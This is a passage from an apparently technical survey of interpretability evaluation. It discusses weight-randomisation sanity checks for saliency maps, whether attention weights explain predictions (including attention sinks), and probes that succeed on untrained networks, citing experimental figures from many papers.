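Yona and Greenfeld describe the problem with the usual tasks in causal terms. The task determines what the trained model learns, and also which images researchers use to compare the maps, so it is a confounder. They propose averaging over tasks:

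Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · P(t | x)

Here S is the saliency map, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, M′ is a random network, and P(t | x) is the probability of task t given image x. Using only the ordinary tasks gives the 2018 test.

They then built tasks on which a trained network should differ from a random one. In one, they erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell the damaged digits from the intact ones. In another, they sometimes added a rectangle or an empty circle to the picture, and trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit. Both networks reached 99% accuracy. In a third, they placed two small photographs together, such as one of an espresso and one of a baboon, and only one photograph determined the label.

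Guided backpropagation did well on all of these. With the added shapes, for example, it highlighted the shape for one network and the digit for the other, and both maps differed visibly from the random network's. Plain gradients did equally well, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason in this test to prefer either method.

The evidence consists of example images, without similarity scores. Yona and Greenfeld also designed the tasks so that a trained network's early layers would differ from a random network's, and guided backpropagation is known to depend on the early layers. Their results refute the claim that guided backpropagation's maps are independent of the model, but they don't show that the maps reflect the later layers, and the original problem remains for an engineer with an ordinary single-object classifier.

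Results can also differ between images and text. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) tested integrated gradients, with and without the final multiplication by the input, on Inception and on a BERT model trained to classify sentences as positive or negative. On images, the SSIM after randomisation was almost twice as high with the multiplication as without it. On text, the explanations from both versions changed so much that the median similarity was near zero.

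A text model represents each word as a long vector, and the method adds up the scores along that vector to get one number per word. Positive and negative scores tend to cancel, and the vectors, unlike images, have no outlines to preserve. Part of the contrast between text and images comes from the similarity measures, since Kokhlikyan and colleagues used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. The rank correlation for the image maps also fell to near zero as soon as the last layer was random. Kokhlikyan and colleagues advise computing each explanation with and without multiplying by the input, which shows how much of its structure comes from the input.

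### Noise gets the best score

In the randomisation test, lower similarity counts as better. Binder and colleagues show what this rewards. For two patches A and B from the same position in two maps, SSIM is

[(2μ_Aμ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

where μ is a patch's mean, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance between the patches, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. If the covariance can't be negative, the expected size of this score is smallest when the covariance is zero, and independent random noise has zero covariance. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for rank correlation and for a normalised squared difference, so changing the measure doesn't remove the problem.

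A program that drew fresh noise for every map would therefore do extremely well on the test without using the model. Real gradients aren't drawn at random, but in deep ReLU networks they vary so sharply that their statistics resemble those of noise. This may explain some of the plain gradient's good performance.

Binder and colleagues also compared the randomisation test with an occlusion test, which measures faithfulness by the model's output. They blurred the 30 patches each map ranked highest, one after another, and measured how far the network's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient, input times gradient and integrated gradients, but guided backpropagation had done worse than all three in the randomisation test.

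*Playing the network backward* gives a more recent example from ViT-B/16, a transformer image classifier. After weight randomisation, plain gradient maps had a rank correlation of −0.003 with the originals, while maps from AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, had a correlation of 0.124. But removing the pixels that AttnLRP ranked highest lowered the class score more than removing those the gradient ranked highest. The average score over the first 20% of removals was 6.43 for AttnLRP and 8.08 for the gradient.

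Occlusion isn't a neutral test either. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that it produces unnatural images and that different ways of covering a region give different results. It is also less informative for photographs of a single object, because blurring the object will lower the network's confidence regardless of how the explanation method located it. A method that merely outlines objects could do well on occlusion and fail the randomisation test, and both results would be right.

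### Two repaired tests

Hedström and colleagues propose two replacements for the original, which they call the Model Parameter Randomisation Test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT reduces the influence of noise:

1. Make 50 copies of the image, each with a little random noise added.
2. Compute the trained network's map for every copy and average the maps.
3. Randomise part of the network and do the same with the same copies.
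4. Compare the two averages, then randomise the next layer and repeat.

Averaging made the gradient and SmoothGrad maps look considerably less sensitive to the weights and hardly affected guided backpropagation, as Binder and colleagues' argument predicts. But the effect on the overall comparison was small. The largest SSIM gap between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so about nine tenths remained. Averaging also requires many more computations, and Hedström and colleagues note that noisiness may be a real property of a method, which users would still face even if the test averaged it out.

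Efficient MPRT does not compare the maps pixel by pixel. Its steps are:

1. Compute the trained network's map e and sort its pixel values into 100 bins.
2. Calculate the entropy ξ(e) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i. It is low if most pixels fall into a few bins and high if they are spread evenly.
3. Randomise the whole network at once and calculate the entropy ξ(ê) of the new map ê.
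4. Report the relative increase, (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e).

The score is the relative increase in the map's disorder after the network is randomised, so an increase from 2.0 to 2.5 gives 0.25. The idea is that a random network's output is less informative, so a faithful map of it should be more disordered. The test needs only two maps, one from before randomisation and one from after, and the order of the layers no longer matters.

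But the entropy does not depend on where the pixels are. If randomisation moved the highlighted region from a dog to the grass behind it and left the distribution of values the same, the score would be zero, as it would be if the map had not changed. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a method ignores the model.

Under Efficient MPRT, guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, and no method was best across all datasets and networks. Hedström and colleagues also included random maps as a control. These ranked lower than under the original test, as they should, but in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP ranked below them.

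On the 2023 standard for evaluation scores, where 1 is perfect, the original weight-randomisation test scored between 0.52 and 0.69, Smooth MPRT between 0.53 and 0.69, and Efficient MPRT between 0.55 and 0.74. Efficient MPRT beat the original in 12 of 16 settings, often by a small margin. The repairs help a little, but none of the three tests is reliable enough to rank explanation methods on its own.

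### Comparing with two random networks

*Playing the network backward* proposes a different reference point. It describes a backward explanation as a set of paths from the network's output towards the pixels, each with a probability. The Hellinger distance between two such sets of probabilities, P and Q, is H = √(1 − Σ √(P(ζ)Q(ζ))), summed over all paths ζ. H is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the networks have no paths in common.

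Two independently randomised copies of a network were usually 0.94 to 0.97 apart, averaged over 500 pairs, rather than 1. A path stops when it reaches an inactive neuron, and some neurons are inactive in both copies, so the networks share some short paths by chance. Counting only the paths that reached the pixels raised the distance to about 1. A trained and a random network at distance 0.95 may therefore be as far apart as unrelated networks get, and the distance doesn't mean that 5% of the trained calculation has survived.

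The same reasoning explains the correlation of 0.4 that Sundararajan and Taly found. For ordinary maps, though, the double-random baseline can't be the only comparison. An edge detector gives identical maps for any two networks, whether both are random or one is trained. Its result would therefore match the baseline, and a careless reader could take that as a pass.

A large distance between paths does not make up for a map that stays the same when the weights are randomised. On ViT-B/16, one of the methods proposed in *Playing the network backward* reached the double-random distance, yet its maps kept a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals, the highest of any method tested. The paper concludes that the calculation depends on the weights but that much of this dependence is lost when the paths are reduced to a picture. The picture is still inadequate for debugging.

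### What a failure or a pass supports

If a method fails the test, its maps barely depend on the randomised weights, for the networks, images and measure used. This is a good reason not to use the maps to look for faults in those weights. Failure doesn't show that the maps are wrong about the trained network, or that the method would fail on every other task. The evidence against a method is strongest when every weight is randomised, the comparison keeps positive and negative signs where they carry meaning, and the maps from before and after randomisation are much more alike than maps of different images.

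Passing the test shows much less than failing it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should satisfy. That description is too strong when only part of the model is randomised, given Binder and colleagues' argument that a faithful map should sometimes stay similar. Passing also doesn't rule out that the map is noise.

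Developers can also modify a method so that it passes the test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies input times gradient and LRP by using the gradients of all the class scores instead of only the chosen one. The paper says that the change "possibly" improves the maps. This caution is appropriate because passing the test doesn't establish that the maps are better.

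Binder and colleagues recommend using the similarity score only to decide whether randomisation has an effect, not to choose between methods that pass. Hedström and colleagues conclude that all ten methods they tested, including guided backpropagation, pass by that standard.

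## Attention weights as explanations

A researcher has to run a separate method on the network to get a saliency map, but attention weights are already part of the network's calculation and are easy to display as a heat map over the words of a text. Many papers presented such heat maps as explanations, and in 2019 researchers began to debate whether this was justified.

### A three-word example

Attention combines several vectors into one. Suppose a network classifies the review "truly awful film". It computes a score for each word, say 0, 2 and 1. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. The network multiplies each word's vector by its weight, adds up the results and bases its prediction on the sum.

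The effect of an attention weight also depends on the vector it multiplies, so a weight of 0.67 on *awful* does not necessarily mean that the word accounts for two thirds of the prediction. It is natural to read the weight that way because the weights are never negative and always sum to one. In this made-up example, each vector is a single number, and negative numbers count towards a bad review.

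| What each vector contains | truly | awful | film | Weighted sum | Sum after swapping the weights of "awful" and "film" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own word | 0 | −3 | 0 | −2.01 | −0.72 |
| A mixture of the whole text | −2.0 | −2.1 | −1.9 | −2.04 | −1.96 |

Moving the attention matters a great deal in the first row and hardly at all in the second. The 2019 studies mostly tested networks of the second kind. Their recurrent encoders read the text word by word and carry information along, so the vector at "film" may already contain the effect of "awful".

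### The case against attention

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They tested this on film reviews, news, hospital notes, question answering and pairs of sentences, mainly with a BiLSTM, a recurrent encoder that reads text in both directions.

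They first compared the attention on each word with its gradient and with a leave-one-out measure, which is how much the prediction changes when that word is removed. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of words and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. On IMDb film reviews, attention and gradients had an average τ of 0.37, meaning they ordered a little over two thirds of word pairs the same way. For posts about hockey or baseball, τ was only about 0.1. With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, the IMDb figure rose to about 0.65.

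Jain and Wallace don't treat gradients as ground truth, and they acknowledge that irrelevant words may add noise to τ. But the same noise should have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, which was higher on nearly every dataset.

Next, they shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times and kept everything else fixed. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste", and shuffling them changed the output by a median of only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the original that changed the output by at most 0.01. For this review, they found weights that emphasised "was" instead. For many other texts, they found weights that differed from the original by almost the maximum possible on their measure. The main exception was hospital notes of patients with diabetes, where a few words reveal the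 diagnosis and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the weaker claim that attention identifies the important inputs to the attention layer, which may already be mixtures of many words. In trained text classifiers, they set some attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one and checked whether the predicted class changed. Some of their models attend to whole sentences, usually ten or fewer per document. In these models, for 84% to 90% of documents, neither zeroing the largest weight nor zeroing a random one changed the class. Redundancy probably explains part of this, since several sentences in a question about sport may each reveal the topic.

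They then removed items in order of attention weight, highest first, until the predicted class changed, and repeated this with items ranked by gradient. In every model with an encoder, the number of texts in which the gradient ranking needed fewer removals was at least 1.6 times the number in which the attention ranking did. The attention ranking still often did better than a random order. In models without an encoder, it generally did as well as the gradient ranking or better, which fits Jain and Wallace's result for the simpler encoder.

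### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the weak correlations convincing but objected to the experiments with altered attention. A trained network computes its attention weights from parameters learned jointly with the rest of the network, whereas Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for every text, without using those parameters. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the classifier reduces them to one number, so it is no surprise that other sets of weights give the same number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention can be one valid explanation without being the only one.

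They first retrained the network with all attention weights held equal. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and reach 1 for a perfect classifier.

| Task | Learned attention | Equal attention |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, from hospital notes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Type of anaemia, from hospital notes | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDb film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Single sentences from film reviews (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 |
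| World or business news (AG News) | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Hockey or baseball posts (20 Newsgroups) | 0.942 | 0.934 |

On the last three tasks, equal attention lowered the score by less than 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the two news datasets from their later tests because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". This weakens part of Jain and Wallace's evidence, since shuffling attention weights that the task doesn't need should have little effect. It is also a reason not to trust attention heat maps on those tasks.

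They next trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting weights. On SST, attention varied little between them. For patients without diabetes, it varied so much that Jain and Wallace's altered weights looked less remarkable. That is a fair reply to the experiment, but it won't reassure anyone reading a single heat map, because retraining might produce a different one. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) found the same problem in small transformers trained to match brackets, whose attention patterns differed between random starts.

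Wiegreffe and Pinter also built a diagnostic model that processes each word separately and whose attention weights can be set from outside. It scored 0.905 on IMDb with the BiLSTM's weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, and 0.863 with equal weights. The corresponding scores on diabetes were 0.753, 0.699 and 0.404. The BiLSTM's attention therefore contains information about which words matter for the task. But this test measures how useful the weights are to a different network, so it can't show that the BiLSTM itself relied on those words.

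Finally, they trained a second complete network to copy the first one's predictions with attention as different as possible. This is a fairer test than Jain and Wallace's, because one set of parameters has to work for every text. On IMDb, the second network scored 0.905, as good as the original, and its attention differed by an average of 0.615, out of a maximum of about 0.69. But the diagnostic model scored only 0.700 when it used the second network's attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the earlier experiment exaggerated how easy attention is to manipulate, but they confirm that models can make the same predictions with very different attention. They advise caution to anyone looking for a single faithful explanation.

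### A different kind of fault

These experiments show a different fault from guided backpropagation's, one closer to several explanations fitting equally well. In Jain and Wallace's experiments, the explanation changes while the network's output stays almost the same, whereas guided backpropagation gives almost the same explanation when the network changes. None of the three papers compares attention in trained and untrained networks, so none shows that attention is insensitive to what a network learned.

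The test with equal attention is closer to the randomisation test, because it replaces a learned component with one that has learned nothing. But the network's accuracy is what hardly changed, not an explanation or a score for one, so the result shows that the task didn't need learned attention.

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, ran a similar test on transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. In one version, they fixed the attention weights at random values, the same for every text, and trained the rest of the model. It classified 92.56% of Yelp reviews correctly, compared with 90.55% for an ordinary transformer. But when the task was to look up a value in a list of up to 30 pairs, its accuracy was only 11.24%, compared with 100% for the ordinary transformer. Since only the lookup required learned attention,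 an attention map has a much better chance of explaining that task than the review classification.

In another version, Dong and colleagues froze only the weights that turn vectors into attention scores. The attention could still change with the text, and the model scored 97.01% on the lookup. It also formed induction heads, which are attention units that attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. So a recognisable attention pattern can form even if training never changes the weights that compute the scores. This is not a null model, though, because the rest of it was trained.

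### Trained and random transformers

Most direct comparisons of trained models with untrained or randomised ones involve images, and they suggest that attention maps depend on training. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers* (2024) found that an untrained image transformer attends evenly to the whole picture, while a pre-trained one already separates the main object from the background. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) reports that randomising a network's layers destroyed its attention-based maps.

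*Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with Transformer-Based Saliency Maps* (2023) also found that a fully random network produced meaningless maps. But when only the transformer was random and the image-processing layers were trained, the noisy maps still highlighted parts of relevant objects. Some of what such a map shows may therefore come from the layers before attention.

These three papers rely on example pictures. *qZACH-ViT* measured the change for maps that combine attention across layers with gradients. Cosine similarity stayed close to 1 but the ranking of image patches changed, the same conflict between measures that it found for its built-in map.

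In language models, part of the attention pattern comes from the architecture. A causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Suppose an untrained model reads three words, and each word spreads its attention evenly over the words the mask allows. After one layer, the first word's vector comes entirely from the first word, the second's comes half from each of the first two, and the third's comes equally from all three. In the second layer, the third word averages these vectors, so its attention over both layers traces back 61% to the first word, 28% to the second and 11% to itself.

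*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) describes this drift towards early tokens in deeper networks. The example leaves out transformers' skip connections. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) included them in a way that adapts to the model. This reduced the mismatch between traced attention and the tokens' measured influence by about 85%, compared with ignoring skip connections or giving them a fixed share. Readers of a map that simply multiplies attention across layers can therefore mistake the effect of the mask for something the model learned.

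### Attention on the first token

Large language models often direct much of their attention to the first token, whatever it is, a pattern researchers call an attention sink. That token is often just a marker for the beginning of the text. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a model with 15 billion parameters that gave the first token 46.7% of its attention on average, and 83% in one layer.

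*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) counted the heads that gave the first token more than 30% of their attention on average.

| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

In most of these heads, the first token receives as much attention in gibberish as in real sentences. The last column contains zeros because those three models compute identical vectors for every copy of the repeated token, so nothing distinguishes the first copy from the others.

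The sink barely depends on what the text means, but it does depend on training. With even attention, the first of 64 tokens would receive about 7% on average, far below the 30% threshold. When Gu and colleagues trained their own models for 20,000 steps, the sink appeared only after one or two thousand steps. An attention map dominated by a sink could therefore easily pass a randomisation test while showing a reader almost nothing about the text.

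Softmax is at least partly responsible for attention sinks. The weights have to sum to one, so a head must attend to something even when no token is relevant. Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a function without this constraint, and no sinks appeared in models of up to a billion parameters. The property that makes attention weights look like shares of importance therefore also helps produce large weights on unimportant tokens. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that the first token is the natural place for these weights because every later token can attend to it, while its own vector never takes in information from the others.

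Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, examined one head in the language model Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the beginning marker, whose vector in this head is so short that the head does almost nothing. For example, a weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 would contribute only 0.09, less than the 0.5 from a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5.

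The marker can still matter a great deal to the model. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks stop tokens from mixing too much. Changing one word in a text, such as "greatest" to "best", disturbed the other tokens' vectors much more without the marker. In a small model trained with the marker always first, removing it raised the prediction error (loss) from 2.69 to 7.56. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites a recent analysis that goes further and argues that the sink encodes global information that shapes the output. So a large weight on the first token doesn't mean either that its content influenced the answer or that the token is useless.

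*Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) found that language tags and punctuation also act as sinks in a translation model. It recommends filtering these tokens out before using attention to match words between languages or to visualise what the model does.

### Current uses of attention maps

Researchers still use attention to study grammar in language models. In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), a classifier trained on BERT's attention maps linked 77% of words to the correct grammatical parent. The paper also found that much of the attention went to a separator token, apparently as a way of doing nothing. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) sorted BERT's maps into five recurring types. Only one type varied enough with the input to be likely to reflect linguistic structure, and it made up 32% to 61% of maps, depending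 on the task. *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (2019) used a BERT with random weights as a baseline, because random sentence encoders had done surprisingly well on other language tasks.

Some researchers have tried to make attention a better explanation. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several proposals, including one that accounts for the length of the vectors, which would discount a sink. It also reports an objection from Bastings and Filippova, who ask why anyone needs faithful attention when saliency methods already exist. This objection is weaker if the saliency method fails the randomisation test. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, defend attention more directly. They isolate the part of attention that affects the output and argue that it has a causal role in predictions that require context.

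Attention maps can also be useful without explaining a prediction. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) uses them to outline objects in images without training a model to do so. The maps from DINOv2 worked well, but artefacts spoiled those from two other image models, DeiT III and CLIP. A researcher can check these outlines against the images, so the maps don't need to be faithful to the model's reasoning.

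*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) uses attention to track learning in small transformers on artificial tasks where the correct attention pattern is known. In one model, two heads narrowed their attention just as the model mastered one part of its task. When training also pushed attention towards the correct pattern, the model learned a hard version of the task in under 1,000 steps, whereas without this help it had made almost no progress after 10,000.

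## Probes that succeed on untrained networks

Probes are used to find out what information a layer's activations contain, whereas saliency maps and attention weights are meant to show which parts of an input matter to a prediction. A probe's result is usually a single number, its accuracy. On several standard tasks, accuracy was almost as high for untrained networks as for trained ones, so it is often insensitive to training. Researchers have proposed several remedies, and some probing results still hold when these are applied.

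### How a probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a translation network represents the tense of a sentence's main verb.

1. Freeze the network's weights, so that nothing in it can change.
2. Run many sentences through it and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a small classifier, the probe, to predict "past" or "present" from those activations alone.
4. Measure the probe's accuracy on new sentences.

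If half the sentences are in the past tense, a probe that predicts tense would score 50% by guessing. *What you can cram into a single vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) explained that people take a higher score to mean the network must be "storing readable tense information" in its activations. That is true, but it is equally true of an untrained network on which the probe succeeds. The score therefore doesn't show that the network learned to represent tense, or that it uses tense when it translates.

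### Untrained sentence encoders

Conneau and colleagues used probes to test for ten properties in the output of networks that turn a sentence into one vector. In one of the hardest tests, they replaced a random noun or verb in half the sentences, turning "real or a ploy" into "real or a spoonful", and the probe had to detect the change. Averaging the sentence's word vectors gave an accuracy of 54.2%, barely above chance. A recurrent network trained to translate English into French gave 73.2%, and the same network with random weights gave 73.3%.

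Conneau and colleagues concluded that the architecture itself must be well suited to representing sentences. But the untrained network's errors differed from people's. In a preliminary comparison, the probe labeled 83% of the sentences as altered, compared with only 38% for people.

Training did help on other properties, such as whether the object of a sentence is singular or plural, where it raised accuracy from 81.9% to 89.1%. It made almost no difference for tense (89.2% and 89.5%), where the averaged word vectors already gave 89.1%. The main verb's tense was also the most common tense in the sentence in 95.2% of the test sentences, so a probe could succeed without finding the main verb. The "untrained" networks also received word vectors trained elsewhere, so they were not entirely untrained.

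In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) randomised the word vectors too. They probed for parts of speech, such as noun or adverb, and varied the number of labelled training sentences. The last column shows the accuracy of giving each word its most frequent tag, without any network.

| Share of the labelled sentences used | Best trained network | Untrained network, first recurrent layer | Most frequent tag |
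|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 89.9% |
| 10% | 96.1% | 90.6% | 88.6% |
| 1% | 94.8% | 74.5% | 81.8% |

The untrained network is only about three points behind with all the data, but with 1% of it the gap is 20 points, and the untrained network does worse than using no network at all. Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with plenty of examples memorises which combinations of neighbouring words go with which tag. To check, they trained probes to identify a neighbouring word from an activation, and probes on untrained networks did better than those on any trained one. A random layer mixes the words together but keeps them recognisable, whereas training seems to discard some of that detail in favour of grammar.

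Comparisons between layers can mislead in the same way. Zhang and Bowman found that the first layer of untrained networks gives better part-of-speech results than the second, at about 93.7% versus 90.5%. The architecture alone can therefore produce this order, so finding it in a trained translation network, as earlier work had, does not by itself show that training puts grammar in the lower layer.

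### Random labels and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the trained network and randomised the labels. For each word in the vocabulary, they drew a part of speech at random and used it every time the word appeared. If they drew "adverb" for "dog", they labelled every "dog" in the data an adverb. To solve this control task, a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its arbitrary label, because it can't work out the label from grammatical information in the activations.

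They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on random ones, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, was almost as accurate on real parts of speech but far more selective.

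| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe could have reached most of its score by memorising each word's usual tag. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units reduced accuracy very little, so most of the probe's capacity was unnecessary. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way of restraining a probe at the time, but it slightly lowered the large probe's selectivity, to 4.1.

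Selectivity can also distinguish trained from untrained networks where accuracy can't. Hewitt and Liang put an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's trained word vectors. With the large probe, part-of-speech accuracy was 97.1% for the untrained network and 97.0% for ELMo's own second layer, but selectivity was 1.6 for the untrained network and 8.8 for the second layer. With the linear probe, selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the second layer.

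The selectivity of 20.6 came from a network whose recurrent layers had learned nothing, though it would look respectable if reported alone. Random labels and a null model are not interchangeable controls, because random labels test what the probe can do by itself, while a null model tests what the architecture and the input contribute.

### The case for the best possible probe

Many researchers prefer simple probes because a complex one might learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject this distinction. They argue that probing should estimate mutual information, which is how much the activations R reduce our uncertainty about the label T:

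I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label T in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations R are known. A real probe can only underestimate the information that the activations carry about the label, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is.

Their next step undermines probing. Processing data cannot add information about a label. If a network gives every sentence different activations, it doesn't remove any either, because the sentence could in principle be recovered from them. If BERT does this, its activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the original sentence. The proof doesn't depend on BERT's weights, so it also covers a random network that keeps sentences distinct. A perfect probe would give both networks the same score, and that score would reflect only the language.

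Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which assigns each word one vector regardless of context. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. Knowing the fastText vector reduced it to 0.39 bits, and knowing BERT's activation reduced it to 0.23, a difference of 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. BERT did better than fastText for parts of speech in only five of the eleven languages tested. For grammatical relations between words, where context matters more, it did better in all eleven, but by at most 12%.

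In the other six languages, BERT's estimate for parts of speech was slightly worse than fastText's, which the theory rules out for perfect probes. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to training real probes on limited data. Real probes therefore also measure how easily the information can be extracted, and Pimentel and colleagues recommend that future work define ease of extraction properly. A representation that makes grammar easy to extract is useful to later layers, so ease of extraction seems closer to what most researchers wanted to know.

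They also object to selectivity as a goal. In the control task, "love" is always a noun or always a verb, while in real English it can be either, so the task is unlike language and rewards pure memorisation. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours those that are bad at memorising, although knowing a language involves a lot of memorising. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a related problem with a probe that works by prompting a language model. The probe scored 74.48% on random labels, which made it look like the least selective method in the paper, although another test in the paper had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe.

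*Pareto Probing* (2020) shows that a probe's accuracy and simplicity can each be gamed if researchers look at only one of them, and recommends treating probing as a trade-off between the two.

### Measuring a probe's effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, combine accuracy and effort in a single number. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send the labels to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability p, sending it takes −log₂ p bits, which is one bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.014 bits when p is 0.99.

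Bob also needs the probe. In the simpler of their two methods, the online code, he trains it as the labels arrive:

1. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels.
2. Both train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses it to encode the next block.
3. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue, with larger and larger blocks, until Bob has all the labels.

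The total number of bits is the description length. It is short if the probe learns the pattern from a few examples and long if it needs most of the data. The second method, the variational code, directly counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights. The two methods generally gave consistent results.

On ELMo's context-free word vectors, a large probe scored 93.7% on real parts of speech and 96.3% on random labels. Selectivity, the first score minus the second, is therefore negative, presumably because a word's random label never changes and its real one sometimes does. But the real labels took only 173 kilobits to describe, compared with 302 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs on this layer, accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight, while the real labels had the shorter description length in all ten.

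Voita and Titov also compared trained ELMo with a version whose layers above the word vectors were random. These are the results for the first of those layers, with description lengths from the online code.

| Property | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, random | Kilobits, trained | Kilobits, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8% | 95.7% | 192 | 294 |
| Type of phrase | 86.4% | 77.6% | 570 | 1,081 |
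| Grammatical relation | 94.0% | 90.3% | 74 | 106 |
| Type of named entity | 95.0% | 93.5% | 27 | 35 |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 92.9% | 90.7% | 51 | 65 |

The random network needed more bits for every property, with one exception in the full results. In predicting whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code was slightly shorter for the random network's second layer than for the trained network's.

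Part of description length's advantage over accuracy comes from the scale. For parts of speech, accuracies of 97.8% and 95.7% look close, but the random network's error rate is almost twice the trained network's. Description length still needs a null model for comparison. The random layer compressed the part-of-speech labels to about 1/38 of the length they would have without any learning, and a reader who didn't see the trained network's 1/59 could easily take that as evidence of learned grammar. The random layer also needed far fewer bits than the trained word vectors alone (294 kilobits against 462), because mixing in the neighbouring words helps even when the mixing is random.

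### Information the network does not need

A property can be present because of training and still be irrelevant to what the network does. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense never varied and could not help with the task. They trained others on the same number of ordinary pairs, then probed both kinds for tense.

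With one recurrent architecture, the probe's accuracy was 82.8% when the task could not use tense and 82.9% when it could. The results for whether the subject was singular or plural were also close, at 78.8% and 79.5%. Automatic rules sorted the sentences by tense, and they agreed with existing tense labels only 89% of the time, so a few present-tense sentences probably got through. Those sentences seem unlikely to explain the nearly identical scores.

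Most of the information came from the word vectors, which had been trained on other text before the experiment. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors in the same architecture, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. In artificial tasks, they found that networks encoded a property well above chance even when it was random noise with respect to the task.

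A randomisation test might well miss this problem. The tense information comes from training, so a fully random network would probably score much lower, and the probe would pass the test. The better comparison is a network trained in the same way on a task that doesn't require tense.

### Removing a property

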